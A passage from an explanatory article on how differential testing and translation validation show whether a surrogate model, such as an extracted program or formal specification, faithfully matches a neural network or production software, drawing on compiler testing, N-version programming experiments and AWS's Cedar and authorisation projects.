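# Differential testing as evidence that a surrogate model is faithful to a learned system

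## What is a surrogate of a learned system, and when is it faithful?

A surrogate is a model that stands in for another model, the original. In machine learning, the original is usually a neural network, a function with thousands to billions of numerical parameters that a training procedure has adjusted on examples. People can rarely read those parameters, so researchers and engineers build a surrogate that is easier to read, run or prove theorems about, such as a decision tree or a short program. They study the surrogate and apply their conclusions to the original. Those conclusions hold for the original only if the two models behave alike, and faithfulness (or fidelity) is the degree to which they do. Two methods from software engineering can help assess faithfulness. Differential testing runs both models on the same inputs and examines every difference in their outputs. Translation validation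 tries to prove, for one particular translation, that no difference exists.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to read a string and name its most frequent character. They then rewrote each network as a program in a dialect of RASP, a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. A one-layer network became a program of 56 lines, but a four-layer network became one of 16,201,616 lines, because the translation creates a separate variable for every route information can take through the layers, and the number of routes grows exponentially with depth. After they deleted the parts that had little effect on the output, both programs shrank to the same three lines, which count how often each character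 occurs, turn the frequencies into scores, and turn the scores into a prediction.

A theorem shows that the long program computes the same function as the network, provided that the network's layer normalisation (a step that rescales internal values) behaves like a fixed linear operation. The evidence for the short program comes from tests. The team accepted a program if it gave the network's answer on at least 90% of randomly generated strings of up to 150 characters, so an accepted program could still differ from the network on up to 10% of the test strings.

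### Translation and simplification

A translation aims to lose nothing. A simplification loses something on purpose, in exchange for a model that is smaller or easier to follow.

Compiled copies are a common kind of translation. A compiler turns a network into code for a particular chip and reorders the arithmetic for speed, but the result should still be the same model. A quantised copy stores the parameters with fewer digits to save memory, and the loss of precision makes it partly a simplification.

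A decision tree, which is a branching series of questions with an answer at the end of each branch, can be an exact or an approximate surrogate. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) converts a network into a tree exactly, and on its benchmark datasets the trees reproduced the networks' classifications perfectly. TREPAN, an older algorithm that *X-TREPAN* (2015) extends, builds an approximate tree by repeatedly expanding the branch that most improves the match with the network. An automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time, is a natural surrogate for a network that accepts or rejects strings.

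Linear models simplify the most. A weighted sum of the inputs will seldom match a network everywhere, so practitioners often fit one around a single input and claim a match only nearby. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) checks such local claims by generating 50,000 artificial inputs within a set radius and measuring the typical gap between the two models' predicted probabilities. A global surrogate covers the whole input domain, the set of inputs over which someone claims agreement. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate may smooth away regions where the original behaves differently. A claim that a linear model matches a network is therefore definite only if it specifies the domain.

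A circuit is a subset of a network's own components that is meant to account for one of its behaviours. Huang and colleagues contrast circuits, which usually apply to one input length or sentence template, with programs, which handle strings of any length. They retrained the most-frequent-character network ten times from different random starting points. Pruning the ten networks left seven different computation graphs, but all ten yielded the same program.

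Extracted programs can differ in text and still compute the same thing. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover the source code of transformers that a compiler had built from known RASP programs. It reproduced the code exactly in just over 30% of cases, yet more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the true ones. (Networks built by a compiler have far tidier weights than trained ones, so these rates say little about ordinary networks.)

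Smaller does not always mean less faithful. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, survey methods that shrink a model under the constraint that its predictions stay the same on every possible input. One of them removes trees from a large ensemble and reweights the rest. By the definition above these count as translations, even though they simplify. Where no lossless reduction exists, the builder has to choose, and *Context-Adaptive Inference* writes the choice as an optimisation problem. In effect, one picks the surrogate g that minimises

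(unfaithfulness of g on the inputs of interest) + λ × (complexity of g),

where complexity might be the depth of a tree or the number of rules, and λ sets how much faithfulness the builder will pay for a simpler model.

### Faithfulness and accuracy

Accuracy is how often a model gives the correct answer. Faithfulness is how closely a surrogate matches the original model, whether or not the original is correct. Suppose a network that looks for the most frequent character in a string makes one mistake in four strings, and we have two surrogates for it.

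| Input | Correct answer | Original | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aab | a | a | a | a |
| abbb | b | b | b | b |
| cacc | c | c | c | c |
| bcbcc | c | b | b | c |

Surrogate A copies the mistake in the last row, so its faithfulness is 4 out of 4 and its accuracy is 3 out of 4. Surrogate B has a faithfulness of 3 out of 4 and an accuracy of 4 out of 4. B is the better choice for someone who only wants the right character, but it is useless for finding out when the original fails. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) makes the same distinction between two kinds of attacker who copy a model. A thief wants the copy to be accurate, while an attacker doing reconnaissance wants it to agree with the original model.

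On strings of 101 to 150 characters, the one-layer network of Huang and colleagues was right 98.4% of the time. A program that always counted correctly would give a different answer from the network on the remaining 1.6%, so it would be a less faithful surrogate than a program that also reproduced the network's errors.

Equal accuracy is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness. Two models that are each 90% accurate may err on the same tenth of the inputs or on two separate tenths, so their agreement can lie anywhere between 80% and 100%. For this reason, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, reject test accuracy as a measure of faithfulness. They instead check whether the surrogate and the network rank inputs similarly by confidence, and how often both give the same wrong label to the same input. *NN2Rules* (2022), which turns networks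 into lists of if-then rules, likewise scores agreement separately on inputs the network gets wrong. Faithfulness does not guarantee accuracy either. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) built a linear surrogate that tracked a network closely but predicted medical costs worse than an ordinary linear regression.

A surrogate is judged against the network, even though the network makes mistakes, because a task like recognising a face has no short specification to check outputs against. A sorting routine does have one: return the same items in ascending order. The lack of such a specification is a large part of why people train networks to recognise faces. They have correct labels for a finite collection of examples, and beyond those the only complete record of what the network does is the network itself.

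The training data and settings do not fully determine the function a model learns. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) describes an experiment in which the copier had all the training data and settings, yet the best replica reached only 93.4% fidelity. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* attributes this limit to randomness in training, and finds that nondeterminism in the graphics processor alone is enough to prevent an identical copy.

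The original model can label any input. TREPAN uses it as an "oracle" to label extra examples when too few reach the lower branches of a tree. A tester can likewise use it to label test inputs, without knowing the correct answers. But comparing the surrogate with the original cannot expose a mistake that both models share.

### Grades of sameness

A surrogate S can match the original model M in several senses. For an input x in the input domain X, M(x) is a list of scores, one for each possible answer. The model's decision is argmax M(x), the answer with the highest score. Test inputs are drawn from a probability distribution D, called the test distribution.

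- Equal scores: M(x) = S(x) for every x in X.
- Equal decisions, or decision equivalence: argmax M(x) = argmax S(x) for every x in X. The scores may differ.
- Equal decisions on the tests: argmax M(x) = argmax S(x) for every x in T, where T is a finite subset of X, usually a random sample.
- Close scores with rare exceptions: Pr[‖M(x) − S(x)‖ > ε] ≤ δ for x drawn from D. The outputs lie within ε of each other except on a fraction δ of inputs.
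- Disagreement probability: p = Pr[M(x) differs from S(x)] for x drawn from D. A comparator, the rule that decides whether two outputs count as the same, settles what "differs" means; for classifiers it usually looks at decisions only.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) define the first three for compiled networks in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*. Each implies the next but not the one before. If the comparator compares decisions, decision equivalence also makes p zero for any test distribution over X. The converse fails because, even when p = 0 under D, decisions may differ on inputs that D never produces.

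Closeness of scores has no place in this order, because it neither guarantees matching decisions nor follows from them. If each of the surrogate's scores is within ε of the original's, their decisions can still differ wherever the original's top two scores are within 2ε of each other. Two models can also agree on every decision while one is 51% confident and the other 99%. *Explainable AI by BAPC* (2021) uses a grade based on closeness, "weak (η, δ)-fidelity", with a tolerance that scales with the size of the quantity being modelled.

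A small example shows how the grades of faithfulness differ. Chen and colleagues describe a tiny network that computes ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0, which a compiler simplifies to 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic, but in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step, the first gives 0.19999999999999998 at x = 0 and the second gives 0.2. Let the domain be the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and let each model answer "yes" when its score reaches a threshold.

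With the threshold at 0.25, both models output "no" at 0 and "yes" everywhere else, so they are decision-equivalent even though their scores differ. With the threshold at 0.2, the original still outputs "no" at 0 but the compiled copy outputs "yes", so decision equivalence fails. Testing every number from 1 to 100 would not reveal this disagreement. If D gives all 101 numbers the same chance, p is 1/101, or about 1%, but if D never produces 0, p is zero. The scores stay within a trillionth of each other on the whole domain.

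Real compilers show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues ran three of them on three image classifiers, on both a processor and a graphics card, using 100 random test images per combination. The scores before and after compilation differed in all 18 combinations, by at most about one part in a million, and the labels always agreed. This establishes equal decisions on the test images but not decision equivalence, which the team calls infeasible to verify over an infinite input space.

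Published fidelity figures mostly estimate one of the last two grades, but they use different measures, so the same figure in two papers may mean quite different things. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) uses the share of n inputs on which the surrogate's and the original's predictions match, so one minus this share estimates p. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) scores its trees by F1, which balances missed positives against false ones, on test inputs that the original has labelled. Eshbaugh uses R², the share of the variation in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of such measures, lists 34 works that compare outputs in some way, some from 1995.

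All of these grades concern the two models' outputs, not how the models reach them. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that language models with matching predictions can give weight to different parts of the input.

### Tests and proofs

Sampled tests require only that someone can run both models. They can put an upper bound on p for the distribution that supplied the inputs, but they don't show whether the models agree on any particular untested input, such as the number 0 in the toy case.

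A proof about one translation shows that a particular surrogate agrees with a particular original on every input in the domain. Vidal and Ferry describe an ensemble-pruning algorithm that works this way and must be run again for each new ensemble. It prunes the ensemble, searches for a counterexample (an input on which the pruned and full versions disagree), adds it as a constraint and prunes again. Once the search establishes that no counterexample remains, the two versions are decision-equivalent.

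A proof about the translator covers every translation it produces. Huang and colleagues' theorem is such a proof and applies to any GPT-2-type transformer whose layer normalisation is exactly linear. Trained networks meet that condition only approximately, and the proof assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. The proof also covers only the long program. Later pruning produced the three-line version, and the evidence that this version is faithful is that it met the 90% threshold on random strings.

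## How does differential testing work, and what has it done for formal models of software?

The harder part of testing a program is usually judging whether its output is right, because someone has to know the right answer. Differential testing avoids most of that work by comparing the output with that of a second program that is supposed to do the same job. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how developers at the computer maker DIGITAL used this method to test C compilers, which translate C source code into machine instructions. A computer can run millions of tests, and people need to look at only the few that produce a difference.

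### The steps

A generator produces test inputs, which in McKeeman's case were C programs because he was testing a C compiler. Every compiler in the comparison translated each program, and the translated programs were then run. A comparator put the test in one folder if the compiler under test crashed, in another if it never finished, and in a third if all the translated programs ran to the end but printed different output. It discarded tests on which all the results agreed, and those that crashed one of the other compilers, because the aim was not to find bugs in those compilers.

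The next step is reduction, which shortens the generated programs that exposed a difference. These were typically 500 to 600 lines long, too long for anyone to see what had gone wrong. McKeeman's reducer tried 23 kinds of shortening, such as removing a statement or changing a constant to 1, and reran the test after each one. It kept the change if the problem was still there and undid it otherwise. It stopped when a whole round of attempts produced no change it could keep. This often took 10,000 or more compilations and usually left a program of a few lines.

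Reduction also works on other kinds of input. Suppose a surrogate and a network both name the most frequent character in a string, but they disagree on a string of 60 characters. A reducer deletes one character at a time, keeping each deletion only if the models still disagree. If it ends at "abab", the models probably break ties differently, which would be hard to tell from the original string.

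A person has to read the short test and work out which program is at fault, if either is, because the comparison shows only that the two disagree. Most of the bugs McKeeman's team found were in the comparison compilers, though a significant number were in DIGITAL's own. The person also has to weed out duplicates, because random tests keep triggering the same bug until someone fixes it. The number of disagreements therefore doesn't show how many separate causes there are.

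The developers whose compilers McKeeman tested objected that no customer would ever write programs like his tests, and the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare remarked on a visit that "You cannot fix an infinite number of bugs one at a time." McKeeman accepted much of this and recommended the method for software that already works well, where differences are rare enough to investigate. Many surrogates of neural networks differ from the networks too often for that. At the 90% agreement that Huang and colleagues required, a million tests could produce 100,000 disagreements.

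### Generating valid and varied inputs

Random characters make poor tests for a compiler because it rejects nearly all of them at the first stage, before the rest of its code runs. McKeeman's group built test generators at seven levels of quality, each reaching deeper into the compiler than the last.

| Level | Test input | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random characters | One compiler crashed on a line that was too long |
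| 2 | Valid words and symbols in random order | One crashed on the number 1E1000 |
| 3 | Programs with correct syntax | One refused the legal expression 1==1==1 |
| 4 | Programs with consistent types | Some compiled and ran, which gave the first interesting comparisons |
| 5 | Programs that obey every rule a compiler can check in advance | Most ran, but many stopped on a division by zero |
| 6 | Programs that also obey the rules while running | The tester could discard differences that C permits |
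| 7 | Programs built around a realistic template | They printed their variables, so differences became visible |

To produce programs with correct syntax, the group gave each rule of C's grammar a probability. The generator starts from a symbol that stands for a whole program and repeatedly replaces symbols using rules drawn at random. Many rules refer to themselves (a sum may contain another sum), and if the generator picks those too often, it never finishes the program. The probabilities also determine which programs are common and which are rare, so they define the test distribution.

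The validity of a test program matters because the C standard leaves some operations undefined. A program that shifts a number by more bits than it has may produce any result, so two compilers can treat it differently and both be correct. McKeeman dealt with this by rerunning each suspicious test with a check on every arithmetic operation and dropping the test if a check failed.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random valid programs for testing compilers. The programs use a large part of the C language but are designed to avoid undefined and unspecified behaviour. In three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Csmith had bugs too. According to Frama-C's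 *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011), development versions sometimes generated programs with undefined behaviour that compiled and ran without complaint. These mistakes were caught using Frama-C, a tool that analyses C programs.

One of the compilers was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that much of its translation is correct. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) reproduces the Csmith team's conclusions about it. In every other compiler, the team had found bugs in the middle stages, where most optimisation takes place, but they found none there in CompCert. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler in which they could not find a bug that produced wrong code, after about six years of processor time spent looking. This is useful evidence about proofs as well as testing, because the team did find these bugs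 in every compiler without such a proof.

A generator can also use earlier test results to choose new inputs. NEZHA, a tool that Petsios and colleagues presented in 2017, runs several programs on each input and records how their behaviour compares, such as which ones accept it and which reject it. When an input produces a new combination of behaviours, NEZHA keeps it and makes small changes to it, so the search moves towards inputs that the programs treat differently. It can do this using only the programs' outputs, which suits a tester who cannot see inside one of the models.

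### Deciding what counts as a difference

A comparator that is too strict raises many false alarms. Two correct programs that add the same numbers in different orders may print slightly different totals because of rounding. McKeeman's group was not interested in these differences, so it made the test programs print only a few significant digits. For the compiled image classifiers of Chen and colleagues, a comparator that required equal scores would have flagged every compiled copy, while one that compared labels would have flagged none.

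A loose comparator misses real differences. One that compares only labels ignores confidence, so it will mislead someone who uses the surrogate to find inputs on which the original has low confidence. The tester therefore has to set the tolerance according to the surrogate's purpose, and should do so before seeing the results.

Sometimes the two programs represent the same answer differently. Utting, Webb and Hayes (2022), in *Differential Testing of a Verification Framework for Compiler Optimizations (Experience Paper)*, compared a mathematical model of a compiler's internal language with the compiler itself. At first, 97% of the tests with a true-or-false result failed. Both programs gave the same answers, but one stored them in a single bit and the other in 32. The team changed the translation between the two so that both used 32 bits, and these failures went away. A low agreement rate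 can therefore come entirely from the test setup.

### When both programs make the same mistake

Some engineers of safety-critical systems have gone further and treated agreement as a sign of correctness. They argued that two versions of a program written by teams working separately are unlikely to contain the same fault, so a tester can run huge numbers of cases and assume that the output is right whenever the versions match. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption behind this argument.

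Twenty-seven students at two universities wrote the same program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests. The experimenters then ran it on one million more random inputs and compared its output, 241 true-or-false values per input, with that of a 28th program. This "gold program" had already been through several million tests.

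The students' programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If failures were independent, it would be easy to work out how often two or more programs should fail on the same input. Let pᵢ be the failure rate of version i. The chance that no version fails on a given test is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

and the chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

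If P₀ is the chance that no program fails and P₁ the chance that exactly one does, then 1 − P₀ − P₁ is the chance that at least two fail on the same input. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that about 127 such joint failures would be expected in a million tests. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

The figure of 1,255 is strong evidence against independence, but it is only an upper limit on the number of tests in which two programs gave the same wrong answer. Programs that fail on the same input may make errors in different places among the 241 output values, and comparing their outputs would then still reveal a failure.

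The shared faults came from difficult parts of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles where the specification called for comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but cosines hardly change for angles near zero (those of 0 and 0.01 radians differ by only 0.00005), and the comparison routine, which Knight and Leveson had supplied to stop rounding from causing false alarms, had limited precision. Other programmers, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle at one of the points can be 180 degrees as well as 0. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did.

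Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already debugged. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor changes to the programmers' working environment would do little to prevent correlated failures. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students, and 48 programs passed the acceptance tests. They counted 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Unlike Knight and Leveson, they partly blame the specification, and trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous passages. Having three different programs vote on each answer still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131.

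These results are a serious concern for anyone who uses agreement as evidence of correctness, but they matter much less for faithfulness. Knight and Leveson needed a gold program to know which answers were right, but in a test of faithfulness the original is the gold program by definition, mistakes included. McKeeman describes a commercial case with the same aim. A company that replaces an old compiler wants the new one to behave identically because customers have come to depend on the old behaviour, so differential testing should flag every new result that differs from the old one, even if the new result is correct.

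One part of the problem does carry over to surrogates. The person who builds a surrogate often writes the input generator too, and may well overlook the 180-degree case in both. The models would then disagree on inputs that no test contains. Such inputs can be very hard to hit by accident. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, reports an attempt to map the inputs on which some of the students' programs failed, varying two radar coordinates and holding the rest fixed. The failures formed solid patches. One patch showed up on a grid with points 0.2 apart, but another needed a grid with points a millionth apart, in a space where the coordinates run from −40 to 40. A test just outside such a patch passes and gives no sign that the patch exists.

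### Cedar: proofs about a model, tests of the code

Since the 2010s, engineers have used differential testing to check mathematical models of software against the software itself. The model, which serves as the surrogate, is small and clean enough for proofs, and the engineers want to use those proofs to learn about the code that customers run.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, developed Cedar, a language for writing access rules. In a to-do list application, one Cedar rule might permit users to edit lists they own and another might forbid interns to create lists. When a user attempts an action, a component called the authoriser allows it if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. A second component, the validator, checks rules in advance for errors such as a reference to a property that doesn't exist.

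*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote these components twice. Customers run the version in Rust, a mainstream programming language. The other version is a model in Lean, a language in which people can also write proofs for a computer to check. The model has 1,673 lines and the Rust code has 15,693, a ratio of about one to nine. The Rust figure includes a 4,114-line parser (the part that reads the text of a rule), which has no model. Without the parser, the ratio is about one to seven.

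The team proved that the model denies a request if any "forbid" rule applies, that evaluating a rule the validator has accepted never causes a type error, and that every function in the model eventually stops. While working on these proofs, the team found four bugs. One was an endless loop in the validator, which they found when they tried to prove that the validator always stops. Random testing had missed the loop because it was extremely unlikely to generate an input that triggers it.

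A proof about the Lean model is evidence about the Rust code only if the two behave the same way, which differential testing checks. A generator produces rules, data and access requests, both versions process them, and the results have to match. Each kind of test runs for six hours a day, and most kinds get through millions of inputs in that time. The Lean model is fast enough for this, since its authoriser takes 6 microseconds on a typical input, compared with 10 for the Rust one.

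When the model and the code agree on an input, a property proved about the model's answers also holds for the code's answer on that input. For example, if the model always denies a request to which a "forbid" rule applies, and the Rust code gives the same answer as the model on one such request, the Rust code has denied it too. The two versions therefore can't share a mistake that violates a property the team has proved, but they may still share mistakes in behaviour that no theorem covers.

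The team took several attempts to build the test generator. When rules and data were generated separately, the rules usually mentioned users and properties that didn't exist, so the tests mostly exercised the code for error messages. The team therefore built a generator that first creates a schema (a description of what kinds of users and objects exist), then data that fits the schema, and then rules and requests that refer to the data. This worked better, but in a typical run 35.5% of the conditions in the generated rules were still just the word "true" or "false", which tests very little. Another generator, which builds expressions of many types, reduced that share to 9.7%. The tests had already reached every line of the targeted code before this change, so full line coverage was a poor sign that they were thorough.

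Testing found 21 bugs. Ten came from comparing the Rust code with the Lean model. The other eleven came from property-based testing, which needs no second program and checks random inputs against a general rule, such as that printing a Cedar policy and reading it back gives the same policy. Some of the ten comparison bugs were in the Rust code and others were in the model. The Rust code accepted internet addresses written with octal numbers, which the model did not allow. The model rejected "::", a legal way to write an address. One disagreement was a design problem. The two versions measured the length of a text differently, because length can be counted in bytes, character codes or visible characters. The team decided to drop the feature because it confused users.

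Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests missed, which is unusually candid and makes the project better evidence. Three needed inputs that the generator was very unlikely to produce, three needed malformed inputs that it was not designed to produce, and three were in functions that no test called. One of the nine was in the Rust code for "in", a central operation in the language that checks whether a user belongs to a group. Daily runs of millions of comparisons did not reveal it.

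### Replacing a running system at AWS

In Cedar the model is the standard that the code should match. Another AWS project treated existing code as the standard, which makes it a closer parallel to a surrogate for a learned system. AWS had an authorisation engine, written in Java, that checks access to more than 200 services and runs about a billion times per second. After a decade of use, customers relied on its actual behaviour. The company wanted a replacement that behaved the same way but was easier to change safely.

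*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes the four-year effort. The engineers read the old engine's code and documentation, then wrote a formal specification of its behavior in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They then wrote a fast implementation, proved that its results always match the specification, and translated it automatically into Java. The proof does not show that the specification describes the old engine, so the team checked that by testing.

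In the laboratory, the team compared an early executable version of the specification with the old engine on generated inputs. As with Cedar, random requests were nearly useless, because the engine refuses any request that no rule mentions. So they wrote generators whose requests and rules were very likely to match. After about three person-months of work, the tests had reached 83% of the instructions and revealed 13 differences.

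The team then ran the new engine as a "shadow" throughout 2023. Both engines answered the same real requests, but only the old engine's answers took effect. The team began by comparing answers on 0.1% of the traffic and increased this to 100% as differences became rarer. They found seven more differences, all caused by inaccuracies or gaps in the specification. In one case, the engineers had left milliseconds out of the time, reasoning that rule changes take seconds to spread through a global system anyway. The old engine kept milliseconds, which changed the decision on some real requests. Proving that the new engine met its specification could not have revealed this mistake, because the engine did exactly what the specification required.

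The team fixed differences as they appeared and ran eight versions of the new engine in shadow mode. The last version had no observed differences from the old engine on 10¹⁵ production requests. At a billion requests per second, that many arrive in about twelve days. AWS then switched the two engines' roles and ran the old one as the shadow for another month, again with no observed differences, before turning it off.

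At least for AWS's purpose, these 10¹⁵ comparisons are much stronger evidence than the same number of generated tests would be. The inputs came from the same traffic the engine would later handle, so AWS didn't have to guess what customers send. The comparisons are weaker evidence about requests that customers seldom or never make. Real traffic is highly repetitive, and an attacker looking for a flaw would probably try something outside it.

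### The GraalVM optimiser

Utting and colleagues wanted to prove that the optimiser in GraalVM, a compiler for Java and several other languages, never changes what a program computes. The optimiser consists of many thousands of lines of Java that rearrange a program to make it faster. The team modelled the compiler's internal language and some of its optimisations in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (software that checks proofs and helps people to write them). The internal language had no formal definition, so they had to infer its meaning from the compiler's behaviour.

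They began by testing single arithmetic operations on values at the edges of their range, such as zero and the largest and smallest possible integers. Most operations with two inputs needed only 81 tests. Mathematically, dividing −2,147,483,648 by −1 should give 2,147,483,648, but that is one more than a signed 32-bit integer can hold, so Java wraps around and returns −2,147,483,648. An early version of the model got this case wrong because it used integers of unlimited size. A uniformly random pair of 32-bit numbers would almost never have exposed this error.

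To test whole programs, the team reused GraalVM's unit tests. They translated the test programs into the model, ran them there and compared the results with the compiler's. After many repairs, the model passed 2,538 of 2,544 tests (99.76%). All six failures came from a form of method call that the model did not yet support. These counts exclude tests that could not be translated because they needed features outside the model, which includes about 50 of several hundred kinds of operation and leaves out decimal arithmetic.

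The team also compared the optimisations themselves. They let GraalVM optimise a program and translated the result into Isabelle. Then they translated the original program and let the model optimise it. If the model is faithful, both routes produce the same optimised program, apart from the numbering of its parts. The test is demanding because it reports a difference even when the two optimised programs compute the same thing in different ways.

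Even so, the tests missed an error. The optimiser can remove a condition if its answer can be worked out in advance, either from conditions already passed or from the range of values that a variable can take. The model's handling of ranges was off by one. In every available test, the conditions already passed were enough to remove the condition, so the faulty code never affected the result. A member of the team found the error by reading the model. When the team corrected it and wrote a test that depended on ranges alone, they found another disagreement, because the corrected model now removed a condition that GraalVM left in place.

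The project's proofs depend on these comparisons. *Verifying term graph optimizations using Isabelle/HOL* (2022), which presents the proofs, gives differential testing as the reason for confidence that the model corresponds to the real compiler.

### What the successes relied on

The programs in all three projects were deterministic, at least in the parts under test. Utting and colleagues excluded a test that depended on the timing of parallel threads. If the same input always gives the same output, a difference between two programs must come from the programs or from the tools that compare them. A language model that picks its words partly at random can give different outputs for the same input, so a tester would have to switch off the randomness, or measure how often the original model's outputs differ between runs, before attributing a difference to the surrogate.

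The inputs also had a known structure. Access rules have a grammar and a schema, and GraalVM came with thousands of unit tests that experts had designed to exercise its features. The engineers could use that knowledge to focus their tests on the cases where the logic is complicated. For a trained network that takes photographs as input, no grammar separates the grids of pixels that count as pictures from those that don't, and a tester cannot list the network's features that need testing.

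Finally, the engineers could trace most differences to a specific cause, such as a missing case or a wrong operator, and one correction could remove every disagreement that came from it. The Cedar team could repair the model, the code or even the design of the language. The AWS team treated the old engine as fixed and repaired the specification until no differences were left. Someone who builds a surrogate for a neural network usually has to treat the network as fixed too, since retraining it to remove one disagreement would change its behaviour on many other inputs. But a three-line program that approximates thousands of numerical parameters may disagree with the network in ways that no small correction can fix. The builder then has to make the surrogate more complicated or accept some disagreements.

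## How does translation validation work, and how far can it go with neural networks?

After 10¹⁵ matching answers, AWS still had no guarantee for a request that no customer had ever sent. Only a proof can provide that guarantee. One approach for a compiler is to prove that it translates every possible program correctly, as CompCert's developers did for much of theirs. This is very hard, and every revision of the compiler means redoing the proof. *Translation Validation* (1998), by Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, proposed the more modest goal of leaving the compiler unchanged and trying to prove, after each run, that its output correctly implements the source program.

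The proof compares only the input and output of the run, so it doesn't depend on how the compiler works. This makes the idea attractive for surrogates of neural networks, because nobody can prove that a pruning procedure or a training run always produces a faithful copy, but it may be possible to prove that one particular copy is faithful.

### What a validator needs

Pnueli and colleagues worked with a compiler that generates C from SIGNAL, a language for systems that react continuously to their surroundings. One of their example programs reads a number, counts down to 1 and then reads the next. Given the inputs 3 and 5, it outputs 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on.

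The validator first needs a common way to describe both programs. Pnueli and colleagues describe each as a set of variables, a condition on their starting values, and a rule for which values can follow which. They define a translation as correct if every run of the C program corresponds to a possible run of the SIGNAL program. The C program takes several small steps for each step of the SIGNAL program, and partway through these its variables may match nothing in the original. The definition therefore compares the two programs only at one point in the C program's loop, just after it outputs a number.

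The proof is by induction. The validator shows that the two programs correspond at the start, and that if they correspond before an iteration of the loop, they still correspond after it. The proof therefore covers runs of any length.

Finally, the process has to be automatic because it runs after every compilation. A program called the analyser looks for a proof and writes it down, or produces a counterexample. A much simpler program, the checker, then verifies the proof. A bug in the analyser can waste time, but it can't get a wrong translation accepted unless the checker also has a bug, and the checker is small enough for a person to inspect.

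### Validators for GCC and LLVM

*Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) applies the idea to GCC, a widely used C compiler, with a tool that compares the program before and after each stage of optimisation. One example is a loop that stores the value g × i + 3 at position i of an array, for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The optimised version avoids the multiplication by starting a running value r at 3 and adding g to it on each iteration.

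To prove that both versions store the same values, the tool shows that r = g × i + 3 whenever they reach the start of the loop body. This is true at first, when i is 0 and r is 3. If it is true on one trip, then on the next trip i has become i + 1 and r has become

r + g = (g × i + 3) + g = g × (i + 1) + 3,

so it is still true. The argument holds for every g and for any number of trips, which no set of test runs could cover.

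Necula calls a list of such facts a simulation relation. Each entry pairs a point in the old program with a point in the new one and gives the equations that hold between their variables at those points. A compiler could supply this list as it works, but GCC doesn't, so the tool infers it from the two versions of the program.

The argument also assumes that storing a value in the array never changes g. Necula points out that this can be false, because nothing in the program stops i from running past the end of the array into other memory. The tool makes this assumption because GCC does, as do many C compilers. A validator can therefore share a mistaken assumption with the translator it checks, much as Knight and Leveson's students shared mistakes.

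Necula ran the tool while GCC compiled large programs, including GCC itself and the Linux kernel. The tool made compilation about four times slower and found a known bug in an older version of GCC. Building it took about as much effort as adding one stage to the compiler.

### When the validator rejects a translation

Necula's tool also rejected some correct translations. These false alarms were rare for most optimisations, but for some they affected about 10% of the compiled functions. They occurred when the tool could not identify what GCC had done or show that it was allowed. Better tools can reduce false alarms but can't eliminate them without missing some errors, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent.

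When a validator rejects a translation, it may give a counterexample, which anyone can check by running both programs on it. It may also reject because it ran out of time or reported "unknown", in which case the translation may still be correct. Anyone validating a surrogate should report these two results separately, since only a confirmed counterexample shows that the surrogate is unfaithful.

Alive2, a validator for the LLVM compiler that Lopes, Lee and colleagues presented in 2021, instead aims to avoid false alarms. To keep the problem manageable, it follows loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, so it can accept a wrong translation if the error appears only after more repetitions. It found 47 new bugs when run on LLVM's own unit tests.

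### Exact arithmetic and rounding

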